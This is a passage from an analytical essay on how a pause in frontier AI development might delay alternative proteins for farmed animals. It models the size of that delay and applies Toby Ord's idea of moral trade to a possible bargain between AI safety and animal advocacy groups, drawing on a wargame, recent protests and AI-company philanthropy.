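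| Larger general models, with specialised models exempt | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Chips and all large training runs | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The middle column is the best guess for a five-year pause, because AI will probably speed up some of the physical work, but large tanks and factories will still take time to build. In that column, pass-through for the technology is between about 0.5 and 0.6, higher than the placeholder.

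The exemption for specialised models makes a large difference only if AI speeds up desk work alone. In that case it cuts pass-through by about two thirds, from 0.19 to 0.06. If AI speeds up everything tenfold, the exemption lowers pass-through only from 0.87 to 0.85. An opponent of a pause could therefore object that the largest gains may come from general AI that runs whole research programmes, choosing the experiments, directing the robots, designing the factory and learning from the results. A pause that permitted better protein models but delayed such systems would then impose nearly the full delay on animals.

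A supporter of a pause can reply that companies still make little use of the tools they have, and that better data, more staff and wider use of existing agents might speed up research a great deal without a new frontier model. If such efforts doubled the speed during the pause from 1.3 to 2.6, pass-through would fall from 0.55 to 0.10 with a final speed of 2.9, but would still be 0.74 with a final speed of 10. The reply is strong if future AI is only moderately better at this work than today's tools could be, and weak if future AI can run the whole project. The reply also depends on somebody paying for the data and staff, which a pause would not guarantee.

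In the formula for the expected toll, pass-through applies only to futures in which AI delivers competitive alternatives. The running example's 20% chance of such a future assumes transformative AI, so it makes little sense to combine that figure with the low pass-through of a future where AI only speeds up desk work.

If pass-through is 0.55 instead of 0.3, the expected toll of the five-year example pause rises from 12.8 billion to about 23 billion land animals. At 0.87, it rises to 37 billion. Anyone with high hopes for AI should therefore expect a higher toll from a pause.

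Slow laws could still offset some or all of this delay. Pass-through of 0.55 would delay the technology by 2.75 years. In the earlier example, regulators, legislators and shoppers needed three years to catch up, which is longer than that delay, so the pause would not postpone sales. If these groups could start adapting only once the product existed, animals would wait the full 2.75 years longer.

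### How an indefinite pause would differ

An indefinite pause requires a different calculation because researchers may finish the work before the pause ends. Suppose the remaining work would take 30 years without any AI and 15 years (roughly the period the roadmap post considers) with AI that keeps improving. At the speeds assumed for a pause, it would take about 23 years if governments barred only larger models, 20 if they barred larger models but exempted specialised ones, and 27 if they restricted chips and all large training runs.

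| What governments restrict | Delay if the pause never ends | Pass-through for a 50-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models of every kind | 8 years | 0.16 |
| Larger general models, with specialised models exempt | 5 years | 0.10 |
| Chips and all large training runs | 12 years | 0.25 |

These figures are judgements too, and they depend heavily on the assumed 30 and 15 years. Pass-through looks low because the delay is a small part of 50 years, but the animals would wait longer than under a five-year pause. The exemption also matters more than in a five-year pause, where it would save less than a year. Here it saves three years compared with a ban on larger models of every kind, and seven compared with restrictions on chips and all large training runs.

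Cultivated meat might also never cost less than chicken without stronger AI, because it may need cheap factories and very cheap nutrient processing that only an automated economy can provide. In that case, the delay would last as long as the pause, and pass-through would be close to 1 under any of the three kinds of restriction. An indefinite pause could therefore delay some products by a few years and deprive animals of the whole benefit of others.

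A pause could also move money and people into alternative proteins. If it made frontier AI less attractive to investors, even a tiny share of the money that now goes to AI companies would pay for a lot of cell culture. Some AI researchers would also need other work. As a precedent for helping them, Scher and colleagues mention a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful research to do. If enough money and talent moved, alternative proteins could even arrive sooner than they would without a pause. But Scher and colleagues also expect the treaty to impose costs on industry and financial markets, and investors who have just lost money on AI may be less willing to risk more on alternative proteins.

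## Whether the two groups can strike a bargain

How much a pause harms animals depends partly on its wording and partly on what happens to alternative proteins while it lasts. Safety advocates have some influence over both. Animal advocates have years of experience campaigning against large companies, which safety advocates could use. The two groups might therefore find a version of a pause that both prefer to having no agreement.

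### Trade between people with different values

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither has converted the other, but Paul accepts a small inconvenience because it sends several hundred dollars a year to poor people, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animals for a modest sum.

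Ord calls an exchange a moral trade if differences in the parties' moral views make it possible. In its pure form, each party judges that the exchange makes the world better. Such a trade is possible even when the parties want opposite things. In another of his examples, two colleagues plan to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns on a gun control bill. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so both colleagues would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both admire.

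An alliance is simpler than a trade because neither side has to give anything up. For example, a utilitarian and a Hindu can promote vegetarianism together for different reasons. Animal advocates who already want a pause can join safety advocates in the same way. Only those who expect a pause to hurt animals have a reason to ask for something in return.

Ord checks whether a trade is possible by rating every option by each party's moral view and marking the default, which is what will happen if they don't agree. A party will refuse any option it rates below the default. Among the options that neither party would refuse, an outsider would hope for one that is Pareto optimal, meaning no other option is better for one party and at least as good for the other.

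### A worked example

Suppose that the two groups rate four options as follows, with no pause as the default.

| Option | Safety advocates | Animal advocates |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 0 |
| Blanket pause | +10 | −4 |
| Pause that exempts specialised models | +9 | −1 |
| Same exemption, plus help for alternative proteins | +8 | +1 |

The numbers are invented, and each column has its own scale, so the columns can't be added together. Animal advocates would refuse both the blanket pause and the pause with only an exemption, since each leaves them worse off than no pause. The last option leaves both groups better off than no pause.

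Safety advocates may not have to provide all the help. If halving the help halved both its burden and its benefit, animal advocates would break even and safety advocates would be at +8.5. Any amount between half and all of the help leaves both groups better off, so they would have to negotiate the amount. Ord warns that negotiators can lose much of the possible gain at this stage.

The example probably overstates the benefit of the exemption. A fall in harm from −4 to −1 fits a world in which AI speeds up only desk work, where the exemption removes most of the delay. If AI also doubles the speed of physical work, the exemption lowers pass-through for a five-year pause only from 0.55 to 0.48. The harm then falls from −4 to about −3.5, and the same help leaves animal advocates at −1.5. To bring them back to zero, safety advocates would have to provide 1.75 times as much help. If each unit of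 help reduces safety advocates' gain by the same amount as before, they would still be at +7.25. A deal is still possible, but most of its value to animals would come from the help.

The default also matters. Animal advocates have no veto over a pause, so they can't assume that refusing a deal means no pause. Suppose that governments have a 20% chance of imposing a blanket pause without any bargain. The default is then worth +2 to safety advocates and −0.8 to animal advocates on average. Let *q* be the chance of a pause if the groups campaign together for one that exempts specialised models but includes no help. On the numbers in the table, both gain if

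$$9q > 2 \quad \text{and} \quad -q > -0.8,$$

which holds for any *q* between about 22% and 80%. Animal advocates might therefore accept a pause that they like less than no pause, because it protects them from a worse one. If the deal also includes help, due only when the pause begins, safety advocates gain only if *q* is above 25%. Support from animal advocates would have to raise the chance of a pause by more than five percentage points to be worth that price, and nobody has measured how much difference it would make. If a blanket pause were certain anyway, safety advocates would have no reason to concede anything.

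Michael Dickens would put different ratings in the right-hand column, because he expects a pause to be good for animals in the long run. If he rated the blanket pause at +3, for example, he would support it without a concession. He might still prefer a pause with an exemption, but he could not credibly threaten to withhold his support, since that would hurt the animals he wants to help.

### Trust, and what would have happened anyway

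Ord divides the problem of trust in two. One part, factual trust, is confidence that the other party is keeping its promise. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats. The two movements could check each other more easily because many of their promises would be public, such as an endorsement, a dataset or the text of a proposed treaty. Effort is harder to check, since a safety group could put an exemption for food research in its proposal and then let legislators drop it in a private meeting.

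Repeated dealings help, since a party that cheats loses the benefits of later rounds. Suppose that each group gains one unit a year from a deal. In any year, it could instead gain three by taking the other's help and giving nothing, but that would end the arrangement. If the deal otherwise has a chance δ of continuing from each year to the next, keeping it is worth

$$1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\delta},$$

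which is more than three if δ is above two thirds. The trouble is that success would bring the deal to an end. Once a pause becomes law, safety advocates need animal advocates' support much less, and withdrawing an endorsement at that point would achieve little. Animal advocates should therefore ask for their side of the bargain early. Ord's other remedy is escrow, in which each party deposits money that it forfeits if it breaks the deal.

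Ord adds that trust is a particular problem among consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Under most versions of this view, they should break a promise if nobody could enforce it and their reputation would not suffer. The view is common in effective altruism. But the two movements overlap so much that news of a broken promise would spread quickly.

Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing without the deal. Securing it is a more serious obstacle here, because people already offer some of the obvious concessions without a deal. PauseAI and MIRI already leave room for specialised tools, so a vague promise to spare such tools would add little. A promise to name food research alongside medicine as a reason to permit training a large model would add more. Safety advocates have the same problem, since they could have won an endorsement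 without a deal from someone who agrees with Dickens.

A payment made as part of a bargain may not increase total spending on animals. The blogger jefftk points out in *Counterfactual Trust* that a gift to a charity brings it closer to the point where it can't use more money, which may free other donors' money for other purposes. Suppose a safety donor pays for open data on cell culture, and an animal funder who had planned to pay for it no longer needs to. If the animal funder spends the money on another animal project, animals still benefit. But Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds both animal work and AI safety. If it were the animal funder and moved the money it saved to AI safety, total spending on each cause would be unchanged.

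Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest to establish over short periods, such as a year, and between friends or people whose honesty is well known. He also notes that friends may want to help each other anyway, which is a drawback of trading with them. Both points apply to people who have spent years in the same community.

A market in support could also reward bad behaviour. Ord imagines someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. If safety donors paid animal groups not to oppose a pause, groups with no objection would have an incentive to raise one. The donors would also be paying to remove opposition that hardly exists. Paying animal groups for useful work instead avoids these problems.

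### What each side could offer

| Offer | From | Cost to the group | Can the other side check it? | Does the group control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for specialised models | Safety advocates | Low, apart from loopholes and the risk of biological weapons | Yes, in published proposals | Its own proposals, but not the law |
| Open data for food research | Safety advocates | Money and engineers' time | Yes, once it is public | Partly; companies hold much of the data |
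| Funding for alternative proteins | Safety donors | Less money for AI safety | Yes | Donors do, campaigners don't |
| Opposition to bans on cultivated meat | Safety advocates | Possible loss of conservative allies | Yes, if it is public | Its statements, but not the votes |
| Endorsement of a pause | Animal advocates | Low, unless donors or AI companies object | Yes | Each organisation for itself |
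| Organisers | Animal advocates | Less work on farm campaigns | Partly | Staff, but not volunteers |
| Campaign skill | Animal advocates | Staff time and goodwill at AI companies | Only after a campaign | Its methods, but not the companies' response |

Funding looks like the offer that would help animals most. It could speed up research during a pause and so remove most of the delay, unless future AI would have sped up everything tenfold. Matching investors' 2025 spending on cultivated meat, $74 million, each year for five years would cost $370 million. Doubling the money would not necessarily double the speed, but it could pay for data that companies can't afford to collect. The offer would have to come from wealthy donors, whom a group like PauseAI could at most try to persuade.

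Opposing bans on cultivated meat would be harder for AI safety campaigners than it looks, because they have been gathering allies on both the left and the right. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, would join Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser in the Trump White House, at an event for "pro-human" AI. Some conservative politicians treat cultivated meat as an elite project, so a campaign that wants their votes on AI has good reason to stay out of the argument. A safety donor could support a legal challenge to a ban with less political risk.

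The two groups might find it easier to agree on limits to AI in farming. *Animal advocates should campaign to restrict AI precision* argues against AI-driven precision livestock farming and criticizes an interim international report on the safety of advanced AI for not mentioning animals. Safety groups could take up this demand without weakening a pause, because monitoring a chicken shed doesn't require superintelligence. The limits might also slow the fall in the price of farmed meat. But including them would give farmers a reason to fight a pause campaign they could otherwise ignore.

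Animal advocates could endorse a pause without offending most of the public. According to Faunalytics' *AI In Animal Advocacy*, which cites two large Pew Research Center surveys, Americans do not view AI positively. An animal group that campaigned for faster AI would be taking the less popular side.

The value of animal advocates' campaign skill is less certain. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. Experienced campaigners might help close it, but safety groups already know how to stage a protest. *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that hundreds of people marched to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July. The group Stop the AI Race then planned to stand outside Anthropic's headquarters every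 day until the company met its demands. Protesters there want companies to pause training new models and governments to sign a treaty.

Animal campaigners have won concessions from large companies, usually modest ones. A supermarket can meet a demand for cage-free eggs by changing suppliers, whereas an AI company that stops training new models gives up much of what its investors are paying for. The campaigners' skills are therefore more likely to help win smaller demands, such as independent testing, than a pause.

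Neither movement has anyone who can make a deal on its behalf. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic about AI risk, held in San Francisco in autumn 2026, where people disagreed about the basic aim. One called safety an engineering problem and supported international cooperation to slow the race, another wanted a complete stop to advanced AI, and a third wanted heavy regulation and legal liability. The organiser had chosen a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, hoping that employees of the two companies might meet there and make a deal.

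Animal advocates are no more united. Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation, acknowledges in *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* that advocates disagree on basic questions about how the world should change. Any bargain would therefore be between particular organisations or donors. If PauseAI US promised to seek an exemption for food research, MIRI could still leave that exemption out of the next draft of its treaty. An animal charity that endorsed a pause could not stop another from opposing it. This means that either side should concede less, but also that two willing groups can start without asking anyone else.

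### A pause in the Warsaw wargame

A role-playing exercise in September 2025 gives some idea of the pressures such a deal might face. Sentient Futures, a group that works on the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, brought together 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw. They played the roles of governments, AI companies, meat producers, alternative protein companies, advocates, funders and the media in four rounds over three hours. The organisers adapted the game from one about AI and the race between the United States and China.

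The game's scenario began in January 2029, with China spreading an AI-run system for raising caged chickens at home and across parts of Africa. In the first round, the player in charge of the United States banned cultivated meat by executive order. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI.

The early ban halted progress on alternative proteins in the United States, but they advanced quickly elsewhere. The risk of war led several governments to treat them as strategic infrastructure, and AI sped up product development and production. The players also agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed as the two powers moved towards war.

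The ban came in the first round, so in a bargain, help against bans would have been useful only before the crisis began. The pause failed, which suggests a risk for both groups. A short pause might hold back alternative proteins but end before it made anyone safer, and animal advocates who had already used up their influence on it would have gained little.

The players made these events happen, so the results reflect their assumptions about how governments behave. Sentient Futures calls its opening scenario an amateur forecast and offers the results as a starting point for strategy, not a prediction. The organisers simplified the game to keep it moving, and next time they would require more moves to be about animals rather than the AI race. They list no AI safety campaigners among the roles, so the game could not show whether the two movements would bargain with each other.

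### Cooperation so far

Members of the two communities do meet. Animal advocates and AI researchers gathered in San Francisco in February 2026, according to AInauten's *The Bay Area’s animal welfare movement wants to recruit AI*, which summarizes a March 2026 article in MIT Technology Review. They discussed how to use AI to protect animals, which is a much easier subject than whether to slow AI down.

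Aidan Kankyoku, who took part in the Forum's debate that March, has proposed something closer to a trade. He wants both groups to see themselves as part of one movement for "Making AI Go Well". Animal campaigners would use their skills to win stronger safety commitments from AI companies, and in return alignment researchers would give animals due weight in their work. For example, tests for harmful model behavior would include questions about animals.

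This exchange has practical advantages over a bargain about a pause. Researchers can change a test without waiting for a government, and campaigners can see whether they have. Each side also supplies something the other lacks, since few animal groups have the technical staff to train a model. But the proposal does not cover what should happen to alternative proteins during a pause. That question matters on Kankyoku's own view, because he thinks the rest of the century looks bleak for farmed animals without transformative AI.

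He also reports an objection from Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. If animal advocates press AI companies to train models on their values, every other interest group may do the same, and many of them have more power. Ord would call this a negative moral externality, where a trade makes the world worse in the eyes of people outside it. In this case, it could also harm animals. Kankyoku took the objection seriously but has largely returned to the view that models need specific training on animal welfare, because they don't reliably apply general principles in practical tasks.

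He now leads a team at Anima International that works on this. The organisation led a successful effort to get animal welfare into the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also wants to give AI companies better training data about animals, but says that researchers at these companies will use such data only if they think it improves their models. That creates a tension in Kankyoku's proposal, because staff who need the researchers' cooperation may not want their colleagues picketing the company's offices. Separate organisations could handle the data work and the protests, though the companies might not care about the distinction.

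Campaigners for a pause have meanwhile found other partners. In early 2026, PauseAI joined Pull the Plug, a new British campaign for citizens' assemblies on AI, in a march past AI companies' offices in London. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, about 300 people were there at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Some feared human extinction, while others came over jobs, art, corporate power or the water that data centres use. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

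The march was an alliance of the kind Ord describes, and nobody had to pay anyone else to attend. Transformer mentions no animal group among the participants. A broad coalition would find it harder to promise an exemption, because some of its members object to far more than frontier AI. Several marchers doubted that most people need AI tools at all. One musician wanted to permit AI only for legitimate uses, so someone would have to decide whether using it to develop cultivated chicken qualifies.

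### Money from AI companies

Animal advocates have a financial interest in the outcome because many of them expect large gifts from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price when the company went public in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also matches its employees' gifts of shares. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy and has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees.

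It is unclear how much money will reach animal causes. *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Takvim, reports that the founders' promise is not legally binding, according to the company's listing documents. It also lists animal welfare among the causes that interest employees. If 1% of the founders' pledge went to animals, that would be about $1.1 billion, or 15 times what investors put into cultivated meat in 2025.

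That money rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. A 10% fall would take about $11 billion off the founders' pledge. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. A charity that hopes for a share of the pledge has a reason to worry about anything that might upset investors, including a pause. But a pause's effect on the share price is uncertain, because a halt across the whole industry could spare Anthropic the cost of training new models and protect its existing ones from stronger competitors.

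The donors' own opinions may matter more than the share price. Takvim describes Anthropic's early employees as people who hoped to spend their wealth on reducing the risks of AI. Coxon, who left the company and warned that superintelligence could escape human control, has also pledged to give away at least a tenth of his income. Some of these donors might prefer a charity that supports a pause. Employees also don't always share their employer's politics. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, Pho and Waldron (2026) found that OpenAI workers' political donations had aligned with those of a direct competitor.

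The Warsaw game suggests how money could still influence animal groups. In the game, employees of AI companies became extremely rich and gave the animal movement hundreds of millions of dollars, thanks to early relationships with its funders. Afterwards, the organisers concluded that good relations with AI companies had been essential for funding and legitimacy, and that making powerful enemies could endanger all of the movement's work. A group that acted on these conclusions might avoid the subject of a pause altogether.

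There is no public evidence that an animal group has changed its position on a pause because of such money, or that one has turned money down to protect its independence. It is too early to expect much evidence, since many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. If groups publish their views on a pause before then, it will be easier to tell later whether the gifts changed those views.
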